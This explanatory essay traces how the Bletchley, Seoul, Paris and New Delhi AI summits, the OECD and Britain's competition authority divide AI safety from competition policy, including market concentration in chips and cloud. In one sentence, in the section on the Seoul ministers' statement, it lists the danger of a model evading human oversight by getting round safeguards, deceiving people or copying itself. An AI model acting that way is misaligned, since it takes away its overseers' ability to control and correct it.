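# How international AI forums divide responsibility for safety and competition

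## What safety and competition mean in international AI forums

Governments discuss artificial intelligence at summits of leaders, in the G7 (seven large industrial democracies, joined by the European Union), at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, whose members are mostly rich market economies) and at the United Nations. Since 2023, much of that discussion has concerned the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In these forums, AI safety means preventing serious harm from people misusing AI systems, from the systems failing, or from people losing control over them.

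Competition, unlike safety, concerns who controls the market for AI, and governments have older tools for it. Competition policy consists of the laws, called antitrust law in the United States, and policies that keep markets open to rival firms. Competition authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission and France's Autorité de la concurrence enforce these laws.

Governments and regulators have mostly discussed AI safety and competition in separate meetings. The nations at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI and its risks. For the latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the expert advisory panel. In July 2024, the heads of the EU, British and American competition authorities addressed market power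 in a joint statement on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

### Three meanings of "competition"

The statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 combines competition and industrial policy in one of its priorities. In the copy kept by the Council of the EU, that priority is to make AI innovation thrive by "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development" (a comma is presumably missing after "concentration"). Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of an input it needs. Avoiding it is work for a competition authority, while industrial recovery is work for an industry ministry, and the two bodies may well have opposing aims.

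"Competition" can mean three things. The first is rivalry between firms in a market, that is, whether customers can choose among suppliers and whether new suppliers can enter. The competition authorities' 2024 joint statement was about this kind of competition. According to Digital Watch's *US, EU, UK pledge to protect generative AI market fairness*, the officials worried that a few firms would control specialised chips and large stores of data, that firms already strong in one market would use that strength to dominate AI, and that investments and partnerships with smaller developers would stifle rivals.

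Competitiveness is how well a country's industry does against other countries' industries. Around the Paris summit, this meant investment. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* records that President Macron announced France would attract €109 billion of private investment in data centres and AI projects, and that European governments and companies committed around €200 billion to AI. Such investment need not make any market more open. A government that puts all its support behind one national champion may raise its country's competitiveness while leaving customers at home with fewer suppliers.

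The third meaning is a race between states or laboratories to build stronger AI. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes American and Chinese models trading the lead several times since early 2025. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 the best model from the American company Anthropic led by 2.7%. Such a race can be close even while the domestic market stays concentrated. Competition authorities have no obvious tool for slowing it, since their usual remedy is to increase rivalry.

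The meanings overlap, because the laboratories in the race are often the same firms that compete for customers. The subject here is rivalry between firms, so "competition" below always means that. The other meanings are called "competitiveness" and "the race".

### The AI stack and where few firms supply it

AI products depend on several layers of supply, which people in the industry call the AI stack: energy, chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications. A company that sells an AI assistant to law firms is at the top. It probably pays a model developer each time a lawyer asks a question. The developer trained the model on data it collected or licensed, using chips it owns or rents from a cloud provider. The data centre that houses the chips needs a great deal of electricity. Even if buyers can choose among many suppliers at one layer, those suppliers may have few to choose from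 at the layer below.

Supply is most concentrated in chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so Nvidia's rivals depend on it too. Some publications give Nvidia a much higher figure. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, reports 90%, but that is Nvidia's share of the graphics processor market in 2023, whereas the Stanford figure also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

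Chip ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data omit some owners, so the exact share is uncertain.

Cloud computing is the renting of computing power over the internet, and the share of it held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google depends on how the market is defined. In the second quarter of 2026 the three together held 63% of the market for cloud infrastructure services, but 67% of public cloud, where many customers share a provider's facilities, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). In the third quarter Amazon held 26% of the market for cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%,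 according to Synergy figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

Newcomers are taking some of the established providers' share. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in a year and its share still fell, because the whole market grew by 55%. Some of the fastest growth came from "neoclouds", young companies that mostly rent out AI chips. TelecomTV reports that Synergy's chief analyst told the press that many neoclouds would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

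Rivalry is most visible at the model layer. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% over the same period. According to the brief, the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months.

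Despite these signs of competition, the OECD calls the model market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few large firms dominate it. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, describes the big technology companies in similar terms, pointing to their habit of investing in start-ups or buying them. The OECD's main concern in its brief is that firms can use their position in one layer of the market to gain an advantage in another. A firm that runs a cloud, develops models and sells office software can favour its own model over a rival's, or bundle the model with software that customers already have, even during years of falling prices.

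High market shares are not illegal in themselves, though. Whether concentration harms competition depends on how the firms behave, and the OECD leaves that question to further analysis.

### Four ways safety and competition affect each other

It matters that separate bodies handle safety and competition because the two are linked in at least four ways, and these links do not all work in the same direction.

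Rivalry can push firms to release a model too early. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's summary of the scientific report, describes a trade-off between reaching the market quickly and testing thoroughly. The OECD's figures suggest how sharp this trade-off could be. If a model stays among the best offers for perhaps four months, a developer that spends an extra month on safety tests loses a quarter of that time, and a rival that skips the tests gets the customers. BISI also notes that a firm whose product causes harm loses its reputation, which gives firms a reason to be careful. But this restrains a firm only if customers can trace the harm to the product and the harm comes soon enough to affect this year's decisions. These incentives do not by themselves establish that any particular release came too early.

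Reliance on a few suppliers makes one failure spread. TSMC is the plainest example: an earthquake or a blockade that stopped its factories would cut off new chips for nearly every AI developer at once. The same goes for software. If a hundred banks build their fraud checks on one model and somebody finds a way to fool it, all hundred are exposed on the same day. The OECD brief lists service disruption among the dangers for countries that import most of their AI. Here more competition would help safety, because customers with a second supplier have somewhere to go. (There is something to be said on the other side. A safety regulator can inspect three developers more closely than three hundred.)

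Costly safety rules can shut out small firms. Suppose a government requires a $2 million outside evaluation before any model is released. The rule adds 1% to the cost of a model that a large company spends $200 million developing, but 50% to the cost of a start-up's $4 million model. The start-up may decide to build on a large company's approved model instead, increasing reliance on a few suppliers. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but this reduces safety because small developers can also produce dangerous models.

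This outcome can also arise without rules. The OECD expects that cybersecurity worries could lead customers to buy AI and security products together, which favours firms that sell both. It also warns that dominant firms may shape regulation through lobbying. Its remedies include regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply.

Open models make it easier for new companies to enter the market, but nobody can recall the models once they are released. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, run and modify the model. This mostly helps competition. A start-up can begin from a free model, and the OECD credits open development with lowering entry costs, putting pressure on prices and reducing dependence on a handful of providers. It also cautions that a company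 can use an open model to draw customers into its other products.

The same freedom makes safety difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading irreversibly across borders once the weights are released, and notes that users can remove safeguards fairly easily. Its research priorities include ways to make a model reliably "unlearn" a dangerous capability before release, and tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation. There is little time for this work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. If that gap holds, hacking skills that a company keeps behind its own controls today will be in a freely downloadable model by about the middle of next year.

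Because of these links, a decision about competition is often also a decision about safety, even if nobody intends it. A competition authority that protects open models to help new entrants also affects who can misuse those models, and a safety body that requires expensive tests affects which companies can stay in the market. I don't expect one rule to settle the trade-offs, because more competition may make supply less fragile but worsen the problem of rushed releases.

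### What each kind of forum can bind states to do

Someone has to have the authority to weigh safety and competition against each other. A body's mandate is the set of subjects that governments have authorised it to work on. This is separate from its legal powers, so a forum can have a broad mandate but no power to oblige anyone to act.

Leaders' summits are the most visible forums and have the least legal force. Presidents and prime ministers agree on a declaration, which states intentions but creates no legal duty. Leaders can still draw attention to a subject and start work on it, as they did with the scientific reports that began at Bletchley. The AI summits have moved from one host country to the next, so a subject that one host cares about may drop off the next host's agenda.

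Ministerial groups, such as the G7's digital ministers, work in more detail. Their communiqués have the same standing as a declaration. A minister can direct a department to carry out what the group agreed but cannot commit a parliament to passing a law.

Treaty-based organisations have a founding treaty, permanent staff and fixed rules about which of their acts bind members. The OECD can adopt decisions, which bind its members, but its AI principles are a non-binding recommendation. UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are also recommendations, while the Security Council can bind every UN member on matters of peace and security. Governments can also negotiate a new treaty within such an organisation, which binds the states that ratify it.

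Networks of regulators are made up of agencies, which cannot take on duties for their states, so a network's agreements do not bind governments. But the agencies may have considerable power at home. A competition authority can investigate a firm and, depending on the country, can impose a fine or block a merger, or ask a court to do so. A modest agreement among competition authorities may therefore affect firms more than a declaration endorsed by thirty leaders. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, also have a network, but most of them cannot order a company to do anything.

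Legal force alone is a poor guide to what a forum achieves, then. Four questions, put separately for safety and for competition, allow a fairer comparison:

1. Does the matter appear in the text at all?
2. Did the participants promise to do anything about it?
3. Did they give a particular body the work?
4. Did anybody publish or do anything afterwards?

The answers to these questions can differ. Governments may mention market concentration without promising to reduce it, or promise to reduce it without making anyone responsible for doing so. The fourth question needs the most care because competition authorities open inquiries for their own reasons. An investigation of a chip supplier a year after a summit counts as a result of the summit only if something connects the two, such as a request from the participants or a reference to the summit's text in the authority's documents.

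## The Bletchley and Seoul summits: safety without competition policy

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where its codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Britain and South Korea held the second, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The main texts from the two meetings are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration, which came from leaders, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They cover safety in some detail and competition not at all: the words "competition", "antitrust", "market" and "monopoly" do not appear in any of them. (The closest match is "competences", in a note at the end of the Bletchley text about the legal powers of international organisations.)

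The absence of competition policy is easy to confirm but harder to interpret, because participants at Bletchley discussed monopoly and Britain's competition authority was studying many of the same AI models that autumn.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

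The governments saw two main ways frontier AI could cause harm. People may misuse a model on purpose, or a model may act in ways its developers did not intend and cannot control. The governments worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They also said that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes new abilities hard to predict.

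The Bletchley Declaration gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through safety testing, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and other measures. The wording on transparency is weaker. Governments only "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, so a company that publishes nothing has not broken a commitment.

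Governments kept responsibility for building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for writing policies, which could differ by country, to deal with them. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

In the declaration, governments also listed human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the issues that need attention, and called all of them "critically important". Fairness appears beside transparency and accountability, with no mention of how firms treat their rivals. For cooperation on the wider range of risks, the governments pointed to "existing international fora". That phrase occurs four times in a fairly short text, and "existing fora" once more, but no forum is named. Nothing in the declaration prevents a minister from raising Nvidia's dominance of the chip market elsewhere, but nothing indicates where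 to do so. The phrase also could not give any forum new work, since a forum takes its mandate from its own members.

### Why Britain kept to two risks

Shortly before the summit, the UK government published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public. It defines AI safety broadly enough to include economic harm to individuals, organisations and nations, but limits the summit to misuse and loss of control.

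The officials gave two reasons: these risks were new and urgent, and other groups were already working on the rest. They named the OECD, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation), the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, an intergovernmental partnership) and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. They thought international processes like these, along with each country's domestic ones, should address misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. They also wanted a focused discussion, as they were planning a two-day meeting of about 100 people.

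British officials did not include market power in their examples of wider harm. They never mentioned competition, so Britain cannot be said to have assigned it to another forum. Their reference to domestic processes does leave room for a competition authority, though. Their domestic example was Britain's white paper on AI regulation, which partly prompted the British competition authority's review of AI.

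The UK government did not treat the boundary as absolute, and its discussion paper for the summit covered social harms as well as misuse and loss of control. But *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the government with defining the scope precisely and judges the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance.

Participants at the Bletchley summit did discuss "the risks of market concentration and the potential challenges of monopolisation", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summary mentions this in half a sentence near the end, in a passage on skills, infrastructure and the environment. It also lists eight subjects that participants wanted to take further at later summits, and market concentration is not one of them. The eight include putting companies' voluntary promises into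 law, requiring proof that a model is safe before release, and deciding what to do about open-source models.

A second trace appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of the chairs' notes from the first day's roundtables. It includes a warning from the scientists' table about "the concentration of power we have seen with the internet". The next sentences concern languages, regions and public voices, so the speakers may have meant cultural or political power as much as market share.

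The summit's discussions could hardly have changed its declaration, because countries agreed it on 1 November, the first day, and diplomats normally settle such a text before leaders arrive. The dates therefore don't support the conclusion that governments heard the concern and deleted it. The discussions could still have shaped the next summit's agenda.

### Seoul: named forums and access to resources

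At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders from ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). They called safety, innovation and inclusivity inter-related goals, a wider agenda than Bletchley's. They repeated that organisations developing and deploying frontier AI have a particular responsibility for safety. They also took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary company pledges, and backed the creation of AI safety institutes.

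Paragraph 8 names the forums that Bletchley did not. The leaders wanted to strengthen cooperation on AI governance through the UN and its bodies, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and GPAI. They gave no sign that they meant to include competition, although the wording leaves room for it because some of these forums also work on competition, including the OECD and, within the UN, UNCTAD. They specifically welcomed AI principles, a General Assembly resolution on AI and other general texts on AI or digital policy, and they named no group of competition authorities.

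The next day at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had been at Bletchley but did not sign the statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined as new signatories.

The ministers at Seoul described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. One was a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that evades human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which the risk would be severe without added safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit in France. They also accepted that governments had a role in setting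 up frameworks to manage these risks and in promoting credible outside evaluations. These are still statements of intent, but the ministers named a subject and a date, so readers can check later whether they followed through.

The ministers' section on innovation is the most likely place for competition to appear, but it does not mention the subject. Paragraph 2.1 recognises the importance of developing "AI industry ecosystems", which is closer to competitiveness than to competition. Its examples of legal protections that governments should consider cover personal data, copyright and other intellectual property, but not competition law, which would have fitted easily among them.

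Paragraph 2.3 comes nearest to competition policy. In it, the ministers promise to make "AI-related resources" easier to obtain, especially for smaller firms, start-ups and universities, but also for individuals. They do not define these resources, though the term most likely covers computing power, data and models. The ministers evidently recognised that small firms struggle to obtain them.

A government can widen access to AI resources without making any market more open to competition. Suppose a ministry buys $50 million of computing time from the country's largest cloud provider and gives it to start-ups as vouchers. The start-ups can train models they could not afford before, and the provider has $50 million more in sales. If the provider had been overcharging rivals or keeping its best chips for its own model, it could continue. A competition authority would start by examining the provider's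 conduct and might order it to stop.

The ministers made their promise "while respecting and safeguarding intellectual property rights", which protects whoever already owns the data and models. They did not assign the work to a particular body or set a budget or deadline. By contrast, in the safety section of the same statement, safety institutes share evaluation datasets and the work on thresholds leads up to a named summit.

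### The British competition review

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had started its own study of foundation models six months before Bletchley. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data and can then adapt them to many tasks. Frontier models are mostly foundation models, but the CMA's study also covered small and older ones.

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), published on 4 May to launch its review, set out three topics: competition in developing the models, their effect on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. It left "artificial general intelligence" and wider questions of alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what people intend, to others who were "better placed to address" them. The British state therefore separated safety from competition in almost the same way twice within six months, first in the CMA's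 review and then at the Bletchley summit. The only overlap was in consumer protection, where the CMA planned to ask whether market incentives lead to accurate and safe models.

The CMA published its findings on 18 September 2023, six weeks before the summit. Its press notice, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, presented the report as a way to put healthy competition and consumer protection at the centre of AI development. *Guiding the development of AI*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the seven proposed principles: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. The CMA had counted around 160 foundation models, according to MediaPost's *UK Watchdog Lays Out Principles For Generative AI Models*. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, still saw a real risk of a market "dominated by a few players".

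In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 9 October, Will Hayter (2023), a senior director at the CMA, explained how a market with 160 models could come to be dominated by a few firms. If only a handful of firms can get the inputs for building leading models, they gain a strong position and may offer their models only in closed form, on unfair terms and at unfair prices. With fewer rivals, they also have less reason to improve the models. Customers of downstream products may be unable to switch. If a product improves with the data its users generate, the early leader can extend its lead. The CMA treated all this as uncertain at that stage. Its work was also small in scale, involving 15 to 20 people by Hayter's estimate, equivalent to about ten working full-time for four months.

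By the following spring the authority was more worried. In its update of 11 April 2024, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it described three linked risks:

- Firms that control chips, data or expertise may restrict access to them, to protect themselves from new competitors.
- Firms that are already strong in phones, search or office software may steer customers towards their own models.
- Partnerships between large firms and developers may extend the large firms' power.

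The CMA had found more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. When a cloud company invests in a model developer, the developer gets money and scarce chips, and the cloud company may get early or exclusive use of the model for its own products. The developer may have no other way to survive, and the CMA acknowledged that such deals can help competition. It also noted that some partnerships fall outside merger rules, and that firms may have designed some of them to do so.

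Some of the evidence suggested that the market was not closing. The longer paper of 16 April, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), includes a count by Stanford researchers of 52 open-source models and 21 closed or limited ones released since September. But the number of releases is weak evidence of who has the customers, and most of those models were probably far from the frontier.

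The CMA was already investigating cloud services and looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It promised to make closer use of merger control and to publish a paper on AI chips, a subject it had set aside at the review's launch. It also planned another update for autumn 2024. The timetable on the review's web page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), ends in April 2024, and the CMA describes its current work there as continued monitoring, with occasional AI updates.

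This work has little connection to the summit. No summit prompted the review, which the CMA began after the government asked regulators, in its March 2023 white paper, to think about AI. The April update mentions the Bletchley Declaration once, in a list of international developments the CMA was watching. The CMA added that safety was not directly within its remit.

Yet in the same pages the CMA argued that the two subjects affect each other. It warned that burdensome rules could shut out small firms, but thought well-aimed safety rules could have the opposite effect, because customers who trust AI products are more willing to try them. It also argued that a diversity of suppliers would improve resilience, since finance, health care and defence might all come to depend on a few firms. It endorsed a House of Lords committee's recommendation that the government make market competition an explicit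 aim of its AI policy. The CMA was in effect asking for somebody with a wider mandate to consider both subjects. It addressed this request to the British government and did not suggest that an international summit take it up.

### Was the narrow agenda a good choice?

The main argument for leaving out competition policy is that it made it easier for rival governments to sign. In 2023 the American and Chinese governments agreed a text on catastrophic risks from AI, and a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the roundtables at Bletchley. A paragraph on market concentration would have been about particular companies, most of them American, and Washington might well have objected. Beijing might not have welcomed foreign views on its own technology companies.

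This argument is plausible but unproven. Shortly before the Seoul summit, the UN General Assembly, which includes China and the United States, adopted by consensus a resolution on AI and sustainable development, which the Seoul leaders cited. The two countries could therefore agree on a broader subject. China also signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which includes the phrase about avoiding market concentration, though the United States did not. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' text is weak evidence for the argument. The agenda had widened by then, but other things had also changed, including the host and the format.

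A better argument, I think, is that safety had no institution of its own, while competition authorities had existed for decades, with legal powers and habits of working together. Leaders have little time, and it was reasonable to spend it on setting one up. At Bletchley, Britain launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute. The narrow agenda also produced results quickly. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to back a scientific report.

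Critics thought the narrow focus served the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traces the use of "frontier AI" to an industry body that four AI companies launched in July 2023. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the term "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". His objection concerns which products escape regulation, not who controls the market. But the two are connected, since the companies with popular products to protect in 2023 included some of the largest.

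The summit also depended on those companies. Seven developers had published safety policies just before it, and four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) are also among the firms whose market power concerned the CMA. Governments had no general right to inspect unreleased models, so they needed the developers' consent. This gave the host a reason to avoid discussing antitrust. The summit's documents contain no evidence that this reason influenced the agenda. Officials said that others were dealing with the wider issues, which is enough to explain the agenda.

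The narrow agenda looks weakest in the safety proposals themselves. Some participants at Bletchley suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, with "gates" it must pass before release. Such a rule might be wise, but it might also leave the market to the few companies that can afford the proof. Nobody at the summit had the job of estimating that effect, which the CMA warned about five months later. That gap is forgivable in a first meeting on an unfamiliar danger, but it becomes harder to defend once governments begin turning such ideas into law.

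### The network of safety institutes

The summits produced two lasting pieces of work, both on safety. One is a network of government institutes, which originated in the annex to the Seoul Declaration. Britain also published the annex separately as the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The leaders wanted their institutes to share information about models, monitor incidents and build evaluations together.

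The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, Germany and Italy are not members, although Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul annex. Kenya joined without having been a party to the annex.

The members chose four areas of work: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, looking for common ways of testing it, agreeing on how to interpret the tests, and including countries with less expertise by sharing information and tools. None of the four deals with markets. The last comes closest because it is about access, but the members offer to share only the means of testing models, which doesn't directly help a company build one.

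In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" without adding any economic subject. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities, saying that the science of measurement has to keep pace with the technology. Britain became the network's coordinator.

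The latest meeting took place in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the results. The network has finished its first guidance document, written mainly for independent evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks and make results comparable. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, since a low-effort test may miss a dangerous ability. Members will next work on agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

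This work could still affect competition indirectly. If ten countries each required a $200,000 evaluation of the same model, a small developer would have to pay $2 million to sell in all ten, and might give up on most of them. If the countries agreed on one method and accepted each other's results, the cost could fall to $200,000. Common methods are a step towards that, but the members have not promised to accept each other's results, and they justify the work by better science and public trust.

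The institutes also learn things that would be useful to a competition authority, such as how close the second-best model is to the best, which affects whether customers have a real alternative. The network's published plans include no arrangement for sharing such information with competition authorities, and companies that provide models voluntarily might object to one.

### The scientific report

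The other lasting result is the International AI Safety Report. It began as a "State of the Science" report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, which the countries at Bletchley welcomed, according to the UK government. Britain's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit took note of an interim version and asked for the final one before the Paris summit. Neither summit mentioned markets in its request. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

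## The Paris and New Delhi summits: from market concentration to access

France hosted the third summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris, governments included market concentration in a summit's main text for the first time. In New Delhi, they left out both market concentration and the word "safety", and instead wrote a good deal about access to AI resources such as computing power, data and models.

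### One phrase in the Paris statement

The third of six priorities in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is to make innovation in AI thrive by creating the right conditions for it and by "avoiding market concentration, driving industrial recovery and development".

Governments at the Paris summit wanted to avoid market concentration only as a means to innovation and industrial recovery. Suppose two French model developers want to merge because neither can afford enough chips alone. The merger would leave French customers with one fewer supplier, but it might also give France a developer strong enough to sell abroad. An official could cite the Paris priority either to block the merger or to approve it.

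"Avoiding" is also an odd word to use when one company already supplied most of the chips. It could mean breaking up existing concentration or only preventing more of it. The participants also did not specify which layer of the AI stack they meant.

### What the participants agreed to do

After the priorities, the participants listed three actions "to deliver on" them. The first was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, known as Current AI. Its founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. They meant it to support existing but scattered public and private projects, and to help with data, model development, auditing, computing power, talent and money.

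The platform could reduce concentration a little by making new suppliers possible. For example, if a public fund has paid for a large set of Swahili recordings, a local firm can use them to build speech software for a Kenyan hospital, which then needn't wait for a large foreign company to take an interest. But the platform has no power over large companies, so it cannot demand documents, examine a merger or stop a cloud provider from favouring its own model.

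The same nine countries and Switzerland also adopted a Paris Charter on AI in the public interest. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the charter encourages openness, good data and smaller, more local models, and relies on existing frameworks for accountability. The ten countries set a deadline of 30 June 2025 to work out what each would contribute. They included India and Switzerland, the hosts of the next two summits.

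For the second action, the participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and noted that no earlier AI summit had discussed the subject. For the third, they wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs and working conditions.

The priorities on access, work and sustainability each got an action and someone to carry it out. The priority on innovation and market concentration got neither, unless one counts the public-interest platform, which the participants justified by citing digital divides and the fragmentation of existing projects.

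In paragraph 4, the participants called for "a global reflection" on AI governance that would cover safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. The list omits competition, though it is open-ended and includes the related field of consumer protection, where authorities such as Britain's CMA enforce both kinds of law. Still, the ministers at Seoul had also listed intellectual property among the relevant legal protections and left out competition law. Intellectual property and competition law often conflict, because a copyright or patent gives its owner exclusive control and competition law limits how the owner can use that control.

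The participants did not assign the concentration question to any other forum either. They acknowledged the work of the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the EU, all of which deal with competition somewhere, but only for their AI initiatives. They also wanted to avoid duplication, which would have been a reasonable ground for leaving the subject to competition authorities, but they did not give that reason. The statement does not mention those authorities or any meeting they held at the summit. To follow up on their commitments, the participants looked to four events, including a summit in Kigali and the UN's AI for Good meeting, none of which is a competition forum.

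Safety fared better, though less well than at Seoul. The participants praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for dangerous capabilities ready by the French summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the proposals.

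### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

China, India, the EU, several dozen other countries and some organisations endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

The British government's stated reasons were that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* also reports that a British spokesperson complained about how little the statement contained on global governance.

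The American reasons are less certain. The Carnegie essays infer them from Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at the summit, in which he urged people to talk more about AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

The American and British governments' stated or inferred reasons for not signing do not include the phrase about market concentration, although most of the companies it might apply to are American. The phrase is particularly unlikely to have deterred Britain, because the CMA had been studying concentration in AI since 2023 and British officials had recorded the subject in their own summary of the Bletchley talks.

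Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and it doesn't contain the phrase on markets. This fits the conjecture, but it fits several others equally well, because the New Delhi text also omits the Paris passages on human rights law, gender equality and the UN. At Paris, the participants had reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. At New Delhi, according to Singh and colleagues, the American delegation strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally. The UN passage therefore looks like a bigger obstacle for the United States than the phrase on markets. If so, the two governments had nearly opposite objections to the Paris text, because Britain thought it had too little on global governance and the United States thought it had too much.

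### The New Delhi declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. The United States, Britain, China and Russia are all among them. Other counts are in circulation. Business Today (2026) reported 86 two days after the declaration's date, while The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* has 81 in its headline and 88 in its text. Governments probably went on joining for some days. (The Carnegie essays give 92 countries plus the EU and the fund, which counts the last two twice.)

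The words "safety", "competition", "concentration", "market", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. In an essay on safety in the Carnegie collection, Tejas Bharadwaj counts 15 references to safety in the main text from Bletchley, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The Paris figure is correct only if it includes "safe" as well as "safety". Counting words is a crude method, since a government can deal with a danger under another name.

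A short section called "Secure and Trusted AI" takes the place of safety. In it, the governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also noted that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

Security is a narrower idea than safety. A bank's chatbot is secure if criminals cannot break into it and steal account details. The governments at Bletchley had worried about such attacks, but also about a model behaving in ways its developer never intended, with no attacker involved. Someone could stretch the words "robust" and "trustworthy" in the New Delhi section to cover that second danger. But the governments did not describe it there, and, unlike at Bletchley and Seoul, they placed no particular responsibility on the developers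 of the most capable models.

India's "Safe and Trusted AI" working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, meant especially for poorer countries. In a late change, the declaration apparently renamed the project the "Trusted AI Commons". Governments can choose whether to use it.

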